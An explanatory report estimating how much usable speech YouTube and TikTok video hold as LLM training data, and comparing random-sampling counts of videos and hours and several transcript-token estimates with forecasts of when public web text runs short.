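# How much usable speech and language data video contains, and what it could add when text runs short

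## Why text may run short and how video is counted

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text. Its developers train it on a huge body of writing, the training set, by adjusting the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to improve its predictions of what comes next. Most of that writing comes from the public web. Training sets have grown far faster than the web, and researchers have tried to work out when human text will run short and what could replace it. Video is often suggested because people upload enormous amounts of it, above all to YouTube, and software can turn its speech into text. Calculating whether this would help much requires a unit of measurement.

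### Tokens

Text is measured in tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about 0.8 words. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) derives this figure from a sample of web pages, in which a token averaged 4.4 characters and a word 5.5, counting the space after it (4.4 / 5.5 = 0.8). The paper comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and a 2024 rewrite gives new estimates.

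At 0.8 words per token, a thousand English words make about 1,250 tokens. In an appendix, Villalobos and colleagues mistakenly multiply by 0.8 instead of dividing, so they count an average WhatsApp message of 5.66 words as 4.5 tokens rather than 7.1.

The amount of text in a token also varies, because developers build their own tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. *Motif 3* (2026), a technical report on a recent model, puts its training set at 12.5 trillion tokens by its own tokenizer and at more than 15 trillion by any of the others it compares. The amount also depends on the language. In tests by Villalobos and colleagues, the tokenizer of GPT-2, an older model, averaged 4.15 characters per token on books but only 2.5 on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. For a source as multilingual as YouTube, the ratio of 0.8 is only a convention, but an error of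 20%, or even a factor of two, is small compared with the other uncertainties.

### Why compute grows with the square of the data

Training cost comes in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program works out the correction. With N parameters and D tokens, total compute C is then

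C = 6 × N × D

A developer with a fixed budget can spend it on a large model and little data or on a small model and a lot of data. Hoffmann and colleagues, in the 2022 work that produced a model named Chinchilla, found the lowest error at around 20 tokens per parameter. Developers call this compute-optimal training. Substituting N = D/20 gives

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

so compute rises with the square of the data, since a larger training set calls for a proportionally larger model. Twice the data takes four times the compute, and ten times the data takes a hundred times. Turned round, the formula gives the data that a budget can absorb: D = √(C/0.3). A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, far beyond anything in 2024, would absorb about 408 trillion tokens.

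### The 2024 forecast

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), summarising the rewritten paper under the same title, estimated the effective stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80% chance that models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median year.

The estimate begins with a count of web pages. Google does not publish the size of its index, so Villalobos and colleagues took 100 words whose frequency they knew from a large sample of web text, looked up how many results Google reported for each, and used those counts to estimate the total. They got 250 billion pages, though the true number could be several times higher or lower. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. Their simulation, which draws each input from a range of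 values, gives a median of 510 trillion.

Much of this text is junk, so Villalobos and colleagues adjust for quality. They count one dataset as better than another if training on it gives a better model at similar size. To estimate how much web text is usable, they looked at how much other researchers discarded to get the best results. In one experiment, the best model was trained on a tenth of the original crawl. They estimated that 10% to 40% is usable.

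The repetition adjustment works in the other direction. Developers can train a model on the same text more than once, and the model still learns from later passes, though less each time. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula for how much new text this repetition is equivalent to, with a ceiling between 3 and 15 times the original. Villalobos and colleagues lowered the upper figure to 5, reasoning that a 15-fold gain would take a wastefully large number of passes.

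With mid-range values, the estimate is 510 trillion × 0.2 × 3, or 306 trillion tokens. Raising the repetition gain from 3 to 4 brings it to 408 trillion. That small change moves the estimate from about the headline figure of 300 trillion to about the 400 trillion at which the paper's curves cross. The repetition gain is based on experiments with fewer than a trillion tokens, and whether a dataset of tens of trillions gains as much from a second or fifth pass is still an open question. Developers do repeat data in practice. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists the raw tokens, the number of epochs and the resulting "effective" tokens for every source.

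Training sets had grown by about 2.4 times a year, and the largest in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens. At that pace, a training set would reach the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens in 3.9 years, in 2028. (The published forecast averages this trend with a projection from compute, which barely changes the date.) If the stock is only 100 trillion, this would take 2.6 years, and if it is 1,000 trillion, 5.3 years. A tenfold error in the stock therefore shifts the date by less than three years, and doubling the stock, with video or any other source, would delay it by about nine and a half months.

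When text runs short depends about as much on how developers train models as on how much text exists. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so many developers "overtrain" them, using more tokens than is compute-optimal. At five times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter, a given compute budget covers training on √5, or about 2.2, times as much data, and Villalobos and colleagues moved their projected date to 2027. At a hundred times, they moved it to 2025. Meta had already overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 by a factor of ten.

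In 2022 the same group wrongly forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It later raised its estimate of the stock fivefold because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to train better models than books and papers, and by another factor of two to five because training on the same text more than once worked. Both changes concerned how much of the text was good for training, which is also the hardest thing to know about video.

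Progress also would not stop at the data limit. Developers could keep making models larger without adding data. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this could bring gains equivalent to scaling compute in the ordinary way by up to another factor of 100, before the gains flattened out.

### Training sets in 2025 and 2026

This forecast dates from 2024. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind and published in September 2025, kept the estimate of the stock at 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens and estimated that training sets were growing 2.7-fold a year. It still projected that the largest training runs could use up public human text before 2030.

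Disclosed training sets have reached 30 to 40 trillion tokens. The 2025 figures below come from *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a public table of such disclosures. The 2026 figures come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model card for Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, and *mai 1*, a page of notes on Microsoft's MAI models. Active parameters are those used to process a given token, and they are the N in 6ND. The last two columns are calculated from the other figures.

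| Model | Training tokens | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter | Compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | 14 trillion | 27 billion | 520 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | about 40 trillion | 17 billion | 2,350 | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 32 trillion | 13 billion | 2,460 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 33 trillion | 49 billion | 670 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
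| LongCat-2.0 (2026) | over 35 trillion | about 48 billion | 730 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| MAI-Base-1 (2026) | 30 trillion, plus 3.4 trillion in a later stage | 35 billion | 860 | 6.3 × 10^24 |

Growth of 2.4 times a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 would have given 24 trillion in 2025 and 58 trillion in 2026. Llama 4 Scout's training set was larger than that trend predicts, and those of the 2026 models are much smaller. Epoch's interval has begun, and the largest training set in the table is about 13% of 300 trillion tokens.

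The figures in the table are not enough to conclude that the forecast was too gloomy. Most come from developers who publish their models' weights, and OpenAI and Google never reported the size of the training sets for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. A total may also include more than text, since *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a single budget of vision and text tokens. Epoch AI also expects compute to shift towards reasoning training, in which a small amount of human data is used to generate much more. For DeepSeek's R1 model, tens of millions of human tokens led to trillions of generated ones. Epoch AI says such synthetic data, or pictures, video and sound, could keep training sets growing to 2030 even if human text ran out.

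The limit may also be nearer than the Chinchilla rule implies. All the models in the table except Gemma are sparse, so each token passes through only a small part of the network. Sparse models get more out of a given amount of compute, but they need more data to do it. In scaling experiments from January 2025, the optimal number of tokens per active parameter was about three times the dense figure when one parameter in eight was active, and about six times when one in 32 was. Meta measured an optimum of about 40 tokens per parameter for its dense Llama 3 405B, twice the Chinchilla value. Multiplying that by six gives 240 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens, compared with 115 trillion under the Chinchilla rule.

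The 240 is the product of two measurements made on different data at different scales, so it is less reliable than either. But practice has moved in the same direction. DeepSeek-V4-Pro activates about one parameter in 33. For its compute, the Chinchilla rule gives 5.7 trillion tokens and the sparse ratio gives about 20 trillion, while DeepSeek used 33 trillion. Some of that surplus is presumably ordinary overtraining, done to get a model that takes less compute to run.

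### Counting the words in video

Estimates of the language in video mostly follow one chain of multiplications:

transcript tokens = hours × 60 × speech share × words per minute × tokens per word × usable share

The speech share is the fraction of video time in which someone is speaking intelligibly, so music, silent footage and games without commentary do not count. Each word counts as 1.25 tokens, the inverse of 0.8 words per token. The usable share is the fraction that a developer can obtain, that does not duplicate other material, and that is good enough to train on.

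An hour of uninterrupted talk at 150 words a minute contains 9,000 words, or 11,250 tokens. If we assume, for illustration, that people talk for only half the hour and that only half of what they say is usable, about 2,800 tokens remain. Matching the 300 trillion tokens of text would take 27 billion hours of uninterrupted, fully usable talk, or about a century of uploads at the 500 hours a minute that YouTube has reported.

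People speak at 100 to 160 words a minute, according to the figures Villalobos and colleagues use, so the choice of speaking rate within that range changes the result by at most 60%. The hours and the two shares can each be wrong by much more. The shares can also overlap. A filter that discards garbled transcripts will discard many music videos, and if the speech share has already excluded those, the estimate removes them twice. To avoid this, each factor has to apply only to what the previous one left.

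The comparison with text can mislead in a similar way. The 300 trillion tokens of text include an allowance for training on the same text more than once. A count of filtered transcript tokens that includes each transcript only once should be compared with filtered text without that allowance, which is nearer 100 trillion tokens (510 trillion × 0.2).

### Counting pictures and sound

A transcript leaves out everything in a video except the words. The other way of counting is meant to include the rest. It assigns each picture or each second of video a token equivalent, which is an estimate of how many text tokens it is worth as training data. Villalobos and colleagues use 30 tokens per second of video.

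Speech at 150 words a minute yields 3.1 tokens a second, so even during uninterrupted talk the second method gives a figure almost ten times as high. It also counts every second, whether or not anyone is speaking, and usually leaves out the deduction for quality. If half of the video contains speech and a fifth of that speech is usable, the transcript count falls by another factor of ten, making the second estimate about a hundred times as high for the same hours of video.

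The two figures could both be arithmetically correct, because they count different things. Transcript tokens are text that a developer can add to a training set as is. Token equivalents depend on a conversion rate, and Epoch AI concedes that it is unclear how to set one. Its figure of 30 tokens is a compromise between an estimate that a picture holds about three tokens of information and the hundreds of tokens that image software commonly uses to represent one. At three tokens a second, the pictures would add no more tokens than the speech.

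## Random samples of YouTube and the hours of video they imply

Both ways of counting start from the total hours of uploaded video. YouTube occasionally publishes figures for uploads and viewing, but it doesn't regularly report how many videos it has or their combined length. Outside researchers have had to estimate both, and their best evidence comes from random samples.

A random sample of YouTube is hard to get. Most researchers collect videos through keyword searches, recommendations or lists of known channels, all of which favour popular material. *Counting YouTube Videos via Random Prefix Sampling* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2011) compared a random sample with two collections that researchers had built by following links to related videos. Only 14% of the videos in the random sample had more than 1,000 views, compared with 89% and 52% in the other two. An estimate of video length or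 amount of speech based on the videos YouTube recommends would therefore cover only a small and unusual part of the site.

### Counting videos by their identifiers

Every YouTube video has an 11-character identifier at the end of its web address. Each of the first ten characters can be any of 64 (digits, capital and small letters, the hyphen and the underscore), and the last can be any of 16. That allows 64^10 × 16 = 2^64 identifiers, or about 18.4 quintillion. YouTube picks an unused one at random for each new upload. Zhou and colleagues checked this on two million identifiers and found that all 64 characters appeared about equally often in each of the first ten positions.

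Because YouTube chooses video identifiers at random, a researcher can estimate the number of videos by testing a random sample of identifiers and multiplying the fraction that belong to real videos by 2^64, the number of possible identifiers. This is difficult because the fraction is tiny. If YouTube holds 14 billion videos, only about one identifier in 1.3 billion is in use.

Zhou and colleagues got round this using a quirk of YouTube's search engine that they found by accident. The engine treats a hyphen inside an identifier as a break between words, so a search for the characters before the hyphen returns the videos whose identifiers begin that way. It also ignores capitalization, so a search for four letters covers 2^4 = 16 combinations, each followed by a hyphen. There are 64^5, or 1.07 billion, ways to fill the first five positions, so one search covers one identifier in 67 million.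 Multiplying the average number of videos per search by 67 million gives the total. The published estimate for May 2011 was 502 million videos, which corresponds to about 7.5 videos per search.

This method, random prefix sampling, works only if the search engine returns every video that matches. To test that, Zhou and colleagues took three existing collections of videos and searched for those whose identifiers had a hyphen in fifth place. The searches missed at most 0.3% of them, and the missing videos were very new, blocked, deleted or private. From their formula for the variance, the typical relative error due to chance is about one divided by the square root of the number of videos found, so 400 videos give an error of 5% and 10,000 give 1%.

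Nobody outside YouTube knew why the hyphen trick worked, which left some doubt about whether the samples were truly random. In *Dialing for Videos*, McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023) went back to guessing whole identifiers, as a pollster might dial random telephone numbers. It helped again that YouTube's search ignored capitalization. A string of 11 letters stands for 1,024 identifiers, since each of the first ten letters can be upper or lower case. With this and other shortcuts, each attempt covered about 32,000 identifiers, as co-author Zuckerman explains in *How big is YouTube?*, and roughly one attempt in 50,000 found a video.

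Those rounded figures give one video for every 1.6 billion identifiers, or about 11.5 billion videos in all. The trade publication RedShark News reported a more exact rate of 1.87 billion bad guesses for each of the 10,016 videos in the first sample. Dividing 2^64 by 1.87 billion gives 9.9 billion videos, which agrees with the group's estimate of about 10 billion at the end of 2022.

Dialing took several months. It was useful mainly for showing that prefix sampling, an older and far quicker method, gives similar results, and the group then adopted prefix sampling. The prefixes had to be longer than before because YouTube had grown. With 14 billion videos on the site, a four-letter prefix would match about 209, and YouTube now returns at most 20 per search. McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman (2025), in *One Platform, Four Languages*, used five-character prefixes, which by the same arithmetic match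 about 6.5 videos if all five characters are letters. They collected 246,381 videos this way between September 2023 and March 2024.

Eggleston, Handler and Pacheco (2026) say in *TUBE-CENSUS* that all of these methods are sensitive to changes in YouTube's software, which has turned out to be right. They also say that even the most efficient method needs thousands of requests to find a single video. This applies to dialing but is hard to reconcile with prefix sampling, in which one search usually finds several videos.

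### From 10 billion videos to nearly 15 billion

Zuckerman put the total at 13.3 billion by December 2023, and McGrady's group estimated 14.8 billion in mid-2024, according to the technology site TechSpot. Growth explains nearly all of the rise from 10 billion, since Zuckerman estimated that people posted more than 4 billion videos in 2023 alone. Chance error, at about 1%, is far too small to explain it.

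All these totals cover only public videos. YouTube also hosts private videos and unlisted ones, which anyone with the link can watch. Neither kind appears in search results, so prefix sampling cannot find them, and an outside developer collecting data could not find most of them either. Google could, so the stock available to it is larger than any of these counts by an unknown amount.

The group publishes its results on a website called TubeStats. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026) describe in *TubeStats and TokStats* how the site works and why it has become hard to keep up to date. YouTube increasingly slows down or blocks computers that send many automated requests, which they attribute partly to companies scraping video to train AI models. YouTube has also changed how it streams video, which broke the free program the researchers use to download audio and descriptive data. Later versions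 of the program work around the change, but they need extra software and sometimes fail. When everything works, a new YouTube sample takes a few hours. The June 2024 count is now more than two years old.

### From videos to hours

Converting a number of videos into hours requires their mean length. At 615 seconds, a little over ten minutes,

14 billion × 615 / 3,600 = 2.4 billion hours

McGrady and colleagues found a similar length for videos in three of the four languages they compared, but Hindi videos were much shorter. Shorts are vertical or square YouTube videos that could last up to a minute at the time of the study.

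| Language | Mean length | Median length | Shorts, share of videos | Mean length, 2023 uploads | Median length, 2023 uploads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 635 s | 119 s | 25% | 460 s | 31 s |
| Spanish | 591 s | 148 s | 25% | 458 s | 39 s |
| Hindi | 196 s | 29 s | 58% | 145 s | 21 s |
| Russian | 619 s | 98 s | 31% | 373 s | 23 s |

Pooling the four samples gives a mean of 517 seconds, which would lower the estimate for 14 billion videos to 2.0 billion hours. Neither mean is clearly better. The pooled mean gives Hindi its proper weight, but it covers only four languages and leaves out every video in which the software could not confidently identify one of them.

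The mean is several times the median because a minority of videos are very long. In the first dialing sample, the median was 64 seconds, so about half the videos were shorter than that. The median describes a typical upload well, but estimating total hours requires multiplying the number of videos by the mean. Multiplying 14 billion videos by 64 seconds would give only 250 million hours, about a tenth of the total above.

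In the English sample, the 12% of videos longer than 20 minutes hold at least 60% of the hours. This follows from the published length bands. Even if every other video were as long as its band allows, those videos would contribute only 253 of the 635 seconds in the mean length. Videos of a minute or less make up 40% of the sample but hold at most 2.5% of its hours.

The total hours depend heavily on a fairly small number of long recordings. McGrady (2024), in *There Are 14 Billion Videos on YouTube*, mentions hours-long church services and condo-board meetings among the videos that outnumber the viral hits. If one video in a hundred were an hour-long service, those services would make up about 6% of all the hours. The mean length is also less certain than the number of videos, because a few more or fewer very long livestreams in the sample can shift it noticeably.

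### Twice the videos, the same hours

Omdia, a market research company, gave a much higher count of 29 billion videos for December 2025. Their combined running time was 280,000 years, which is also about 2.45 billion hours. With twice as many videos in the same total time, the mean length is 305 seconds.

Shorts probably don't explain the difference, because they would lower the mean length but still add to the total hours. At 615 seconds each, the 14.8 billion public videos of mid-2024 already lasted 2.53 billion hours, more than Omdia's figure for twice as many videos eighteen months later. With the pooled mean of 517 seconds, Omdia's figure is possible only if the videos added after mid-2024 averaged 83 seconds. Uploads from 2023 averaged about 330 seconds across the four languages, weighted by the number of videos in each.

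YouTube has said since about 2019 that people upload more than 500 hours of video a minute, or 720,000 hours a day. In April 2025 it said that they upload 20 million videos a day. Dividing the daily hours by the daily number of videos gives a mean length of 130 seconds, but the two figures are about six years apart, so the result holds only if the hours uploaded did not grow in the meantime. They probably did. Four billion videos uploaded in 2023, at 330 seconds each, come to about 700 hours a minute, and 20 million a day at the same length would come to about 1,270.

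A rough forward projection from mid-2024 gives a range for the end of 2025:

- **Low:** 14.8 billion videos at 517 seconds, plus eighteen months of uploads at 500 hours a minute, come to 2.5 billion hours.
- **High:** 14.8 billion videos at 615 seconds, plus eighteen months of 20 million uploads a day at 330 seconds, come to 3.5 billion hours.

In both cases there would be about 26 billion videos if nobody deleted any, close to Omdia's 29 billion. The mean length would be about six to eight minutes, so short videos can explain much of the fall from ten minutes towards five, and nearly all of it in the low case. Omdia's method probably also differed somewhat. It may have counted videos that a public search cannot reach, or used a lower mean length for older ones. The two totals both come to about 2.4 billion hours partly by coincidence, since they describe the site eighteen months apart. That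 figure is reasonable for mid-2024 but probably too low for late 2026, though hardly by as much as a factor of two.

### Short video, AI-generated video and other platforms

The shift to short video is recent and uneven. India banned TikTok in June 2020, and YouTube launched Shorts there soon afterwards. In samples taken in early 2024, more than half of the Hindi videos were from 2023, compared with about a quarter of the English ones. Exactly 15 seconds is the length of 16% of the Hindi videos. The median length of English videos fell to 31 seconds for 2023 uploads, a quarter of the median for the whole sample. The number of videos will therefore keep rising quickly, and it will become a less and less reliable measure of the amount of speech.

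AI-generated video is harder to assess. The samples described here were taken between 2022 and June 2024, before tools that produce realistic video from a written prompt were widely available. TubeStats publishes charts of language, category, length and livestreaming, but none of AI-generated material. This matters for training data because a synthetic voice reading a language model's script adds hours to YouTube but no human language. A hand-sorted sample from 2026 could show how common such videos are.

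Zheng and colleagues have a method for sampling TikTok but do not yet give a total. A TikTok identifier has 19 digits, and the first half of its binary form records the second at which the user posted the video. The researchers choose a random second since the platform began, generate tens of thousands of possible values for the other half, and look up each resulting identifier. A sample takes months. They planned to open a public dashboard, TokStats, by September 2026. So far they have found that most TikTok videos come from outside the United States and that the platform is now most popular in Asian countries other than India. TikTok videos are typically short, so even a very large number of them might add few hours. There is even less data on other platforms. Zheng and colleagues quote researchers who wanted to compare several sites but knew of no published random sample except the one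 of YouTube videos.

### Languages by video and by hour

English is the most common language on YouTube, but most videos are in other languages. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, the group behind the dialing study, reports in its summary *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* that English accounts for 32% of the videos whose language software could identify. Hindi follows at 10.5%, then Spanish at 8%, Portuguese at slightly less, and Arabic at just over 6%.

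These are shares of videos, and the shares of hours are quite different. English has three times as many videos as Hindi, but about ten times as many hours when each share is multiplied by the mean video length for that language. Hindi also has more videos than Spanish but less than half as many hours, so a developer would find far less Hindi speech than the video counts suggest.

Estimates of the share for English range from 20% to 40% depending on the software, because many recordings contain music, noise or several languages. For their comparison, McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman used Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition program, which gives a confidence score for the language it detects. For each of the four languages, someone who knew it well checked 90 videos with different scores. The researchers then set a threshold at which at least 75% of the videos were in the language Whisper detected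 and no more than 10% were in another.

Only 36% of the videos that Whisper labelled English met the threshold, compared with 63% for Hindi, 71% for Russian and 86% for Spanish. McGrady and colleagues suggest that varied English accents and English-language music, in the foreground or background, are partly responsible. About 59,000 of the 246,381 videos in the sample, or 24%, were labelled English without much certainty. Some of those probably contain no speech.

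### How much of the time people are talking

The group behind the dialing study watched about a thousand of the sampled videos and sorted them by hand. Nearly 30% were about video games. Uploaders had put just under 13% of the full sample in the gaming category and left almost 56% in the default one, "people and blogs", so their labels alone would not have shown how common gaming videos were. Religious content made up about 3%. The rest included homework assignments, class lectures, recorded Zoom calls, three-second clips of ceremonies, and videos made only of edited still photographs.

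A video's topic is a poor guide to how much speech it contains. Some of the gaming videos were clips without narration, while in others the player gave a running commentary or friends left their microphones on as they played together. TechSpot, summarising the research, reports that 40% of videos are music with no voice-over. These can include gaming videos, since many game clips have only a soundtrack. If that figure is right, at most 60% of videos contain any talk.

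The language data give a similar figure. Whisper placed 28% of the whole sample above the threshold in one of the four languages. Those languages account for a little over half of the videos whose language the group could identify. If the same pattern held for the other languages, roughly half of all videos would contain clearly recognisable language. This is a crude check, because it combines results from two detection programs and because the people who set the thresholds counted singing as well as speech.

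AudioSet, which Google released in 2017, is sometimes used for the same purpose. About half of its roughly two million ten-second YouTube clips are labeled "speech". However, Google chose the clips to cover hundreds of kinds of sound, so they are not a random sample. A clip also gets the label even if someone speaks for only one of its ten seconds. The AudioSet figure's agreement with the other two is therefore weak support at best.

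All three figures describe how many videos or clips contain speech, whereas the speech share defined earlier is a fraction of time. Converting them requires two adjustments, and nobody has measured either on a random sample. People do not talk all the way through a video, which lowers the figure. Videos also differ in length, which could move it in either direction. Long videos include sermons, lectures and board meetings, which are mostly talk, but also some gaming streams with little commentary and hour-long music mixes with none.

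Poor recording quality reduces how much speech can be recovered. According to TechSpot, more than half of the videos have shaky camerawork, only 14% have a professional set or background, and sound quality varies widely. Speech recognition works well on a newsreader in a studio and much less well on a phone video from a loud bar, so some of the talk in these videos is too unclear to count towards the speech share.

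If videos with some speech make up 60% of all hours, and people speak intelligibly for between half and all of that time, then intelligible speech would fill 30% to 60% of all hours. The 2.4 billion hours of video would therefore contain between 720 million and 1.4 billion hours of it.

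## The 2022 Whisper estimate of the words spoken on YouTube

Soon after OpenAI released its speech recognition program Whisper in 2022, a researcher on a paid work trial at Epoch AI estimated that running it on all of YouTube would produce 1.8 trillion tokens of text. Other people have since repeated the calculation with different inputs and got results from about 1 trillion to 7 trillion tokens.

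The question was urgent because the Chinchilla work had just shown that many large models were trained on too little data. Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters but only 780 billion tokens of training text. The researcher calculated that compute-optimal training would have needed 6.7 trillion tokens, and the simpler rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives 10.8 trillion. Yet the researcher relied on an estimate of only about 3.2 trillion tokens of high-quality text.

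### The original calculation

The calculation follows the chain of multiplications given earlier, except that a single percentage replaces both the speech share and the usable share.

1. Uploads averaged about 250 hours of video a minute over 15 years, which makes 250 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 15 = 1.97 billion hours.
2. About 5% of this is public and good enough to train on, which leaves 98.6 million hours.
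3. At 150 words a minute, those hours contain 887 billion words.
4. At two tokens a word, that is 1.8 trillion tokens.

The researcher expected uploads to average 600 hours of video a minute over the following years, which would add 284 billion tokens a year by the same calculation. Transcribing the selected 5% would be affordable, at just under $2 million.

In 2022, another 1.8 trillion tokens would have increased the supply of good text by 56%. The same number would add less than 2% to the roughly 100 trillion tokens of filtered web text in the 2024 estimate by Villalobos and colleagues. The percentage fell because the estimate of text grew about thirtyfold in two years, and no estimate of YouTube has grown nearly as much.

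### Hours, tokens per word and speaking rate

The figure for hours agrees well with an estimate from random sampling, a separate method. The figure covers uploads up to 2022, and adding eighteen months of uploads at 500 to 700 hours a minute would bring it to between 2.4 and 2.5 billion hours by mid-2024. Random sampling gives about 2.4 billion. The agreement is partly luck, because upload figures include private and since-deleted videos, while the samples cover only public videos that still exist.

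The researcher assumed two tokens a word, noting that tokenizers differ. That is too high for English, though it could suit languages that a tokenizer cuts into smaller pieces, and most YouTube videos are not in English. But a comparison with the stock of text must use the same conversion for both. At 1.25 tokens a word, the estimate falls from 1.8 trillion tokens to 1.1 trillion.

Captions offer a check on the speaking rate. Coats (2023), in *A Pipeline for the Large-Scale Acoustic Analysis of Streamed Content*, describes a collection of YouTube's automatic captions from the channels of local councils in Australia and New Zealand. It contains 195.5 million words from 24,031 hours of video, so the rate is

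195.5 million / (24,031 × 60) = 136 words a minute

A larger collection of captions, with 1.6 billion words from 195,641 hours, gives the same rate. Within the Australian and New Zealand collection, the rate ranges from 126 words a minute in Queensland to 140 in Victoria, excluding the Northern Territory, which contributed only 49 hours.

These rates are the number of words divided by the full length of the video, including pauses, votes and people walking to the microphone. If speakers at a meeting talk at 150 words a minute for 91% of the time, the captions will average 136 words a minute, so the captions are compatible with 150 words a minute for uninterrupted speech. Multiplying 136 by the share of the video that is speech would deduct the pauses twice, though this would lower the result by only about a tenth.

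Council meetings are also an unusual kind of video. Gaming commentary has long silences, and an excited presenter may talk much faster than a councillor. A rate of 140 words a minute is a reasonable compromise, and at 1.25 tokens a word it gives 10,500 tokens per hour of speech.

### What the 5% stands for

The 5% figure affects the estimate far more than any of these. The researcher described the discount rates as very difficult to estimate, chose them after talking to people in related fields, and hoped that readers' own figures would be within a factor of ten of them. A difference of up to a factor of ten in either direction would put the estimate of 1.8 trillion tokens anywhere between 0.18 trillion and 18 trillion.

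The 5% has to account for the share of video time that contains speech, as well as whether a video is public and good enough, because nothing else in the calculation removes music, silence and games without commentary. If people are speaking intelligibly for 30% to 60% of the time, as estimated earlier from the random samples, keeping 5% of all video time means keeping 8% to 17% of the speech.

Villalobos and colleagues considered 10% to 40% of web text usable. A developer would therefore arrive at the 5% by treating speech on YouTube as about equal to the poorer end of the web. That guess is defensible but strict. If the developer found the average transcript as useful as the average web page, they would keep several times as much.

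### The recalculation

With 2.4 billion hours of public video, the sum becomes

2.4 billion × 60 × 140 × 1.25 = 25 trillion tokens

This is a ceiling that would be reached only if someone were talking intelligibly during every second of every public video and every word were worth keeping. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training set, at 33 trillion tokens, is already larger. With the 2.5 to 3.5 billion hours projected for the end of 2025, the ceiling is 26 to 37 trillion tokens.

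Five percent of 25 trillion tokens is about 1.3 trillion. This is less than the original 1.8 trillion even though it includes more video, because the correction to tokens per word outweighs the extra hours.

Separating the speech share from the usable share gives the results below, in trillions of tokens.

| Speech share | 10% usable | 20% usable | 40% usable | 100% usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
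| 30% | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.6 |
| 45% | 1.1 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 11.3 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 15.1 |
| 100% | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10.1 | 25.2 |

With a speech share of 30% to 60% and the same usable share as web text, YouTube would yield 0.8 trillion to 6 trillion tokens, or about 1% to 6% of the filtered text on the web. The speech share can change the result by a factor of two and the usable share by a factor of four, so finding out how much of the speech is worth training on would narrow the range more than measuring how much speech there is.

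New uploads add only 190 billion to 350 billion tokens a year, counting 5% of the 700 to 1,270 hours estimated earlier to be uploaded each minute. The higher figure is about 1% of a 33-trillion-token training set.

### Other estimates for YouTube

In 2024, the blog Educating Silicon included YouTube in an estimate of how much useful text exists in the world. It assumed 14.7 billion videos with a mean length of 615 seconds, a quarter of them useful, and 140 spoken words a minute. This gave 5.2 trillion words, or 7 trillion tokens at 0.75 words per token. The conversion used in this report would give about 6.6 trillion tokens.

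This is about four times the Whisper estimate, mainly because it counts 25% of the video instead of 5%, which multiplies the result by five. The extra hours increase it by about a quarter. The lower speaking rate and fewer tokens per word then reduce the total by more than a third.

Educating Silicon chose 25% as a compromise between two findings from the random samples. Among videos with sound, 54% had spoken language in the first minute, and in 18% someone talked to the camera. Both figures count videos rather than hours, so the calculation assumes that the useful quarter are of average length and contain speech throughout. It also makes no separate deduction for quality. If people speak for 45% of all video time, counting 25% of that time keeps more than half of the speech.

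The same blog's figures for web text suggest this is generous. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, holds at least 100 trillion tokens before filtering, and about 45% of it is in English. FineWeb, a widely used dataset of filtered English pages from that archive, has 15 trillion tokens, so filtering kept at most a third of the English text. If filtering also kept a third of the speech on YouTube, a speech share of 45% would give 3.8 trillion tokens.

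Removing all duplicates from FineWeb would cut it by another three-quarters, to 3 or 4 trillion tokens. The same cut may not apply to video. FineWeb combines copies of the web that Common Crawl made at different times since 2013, so the same page can appear many times, whereas each YouTube video appears once in a random sample of identifiers. YouTube also has duplicates, such as re-uploaded clips and songs, but they have a different cause, and there is no reason to expect the same proportion.

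Critics of the idea that scale alone can keep improving AI made a more pessimistic calculation, also in 2024. They started with 150 billion minutes of video, or 2.5 billion hours, but noted that most of it was music, still images, game footage and other material with little or no usable speech. They said the rest held far fewer than the 15 trillion tokens Meta had used to train Llama 3, and they expected that removing duplicates and poor transcripts would further cut the total at least tenfold.

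The first step is valid. At 140 words a minute, 150 billion minutes could hold at most 26 trillion tokens, so a speech share of 30% to 45% leaves 8 to 12 trillion. The tenfold cut brings this to about 1 trillion, close to the corrected Whisper estimate. But the critics gave no measurement to support the tenfold cut, so the agreement only means that two groups made similar guesses about quality.

Educating Silicon also covers TikTok. By the blog's reading, TikTok's transparency reports count 163 billion videos posted between July 2020 and December 2023. Extrapolating to the platform's whole history gives around 250 billion. At 35 seconds each, they would last 2.4 billion hours, as long as all the public video on YouTube.

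If someone is talking in 18% of TikTok videos, the platform holds 3.7 trillion words, or 4.6 trillion tokens. The 18% figure comes from YouTube, though, and the number of videos posted includes some that have since disappeared. Users also often put the same sound clip on many videos, so many of the transcripts would be duplicates.

### Hindi, a language with less text on the web

A worldwide total hides the languages for which transcripts might matter most. The web has far less text in Hindi than in English, for example. With Hindi's share of videos and their mean length from the random samples, the amount of Hindi video is

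14 billion × 10.5% × 196 / 3,600 = 80 million hours

Using the mean length of all videos would have given 250 million hours, three times too many. Even 80 million may be too high, because the formula applies Hindi's 10.5% share to all 14 billion videos, although that share was calculated only from videos in which software could identify the language.

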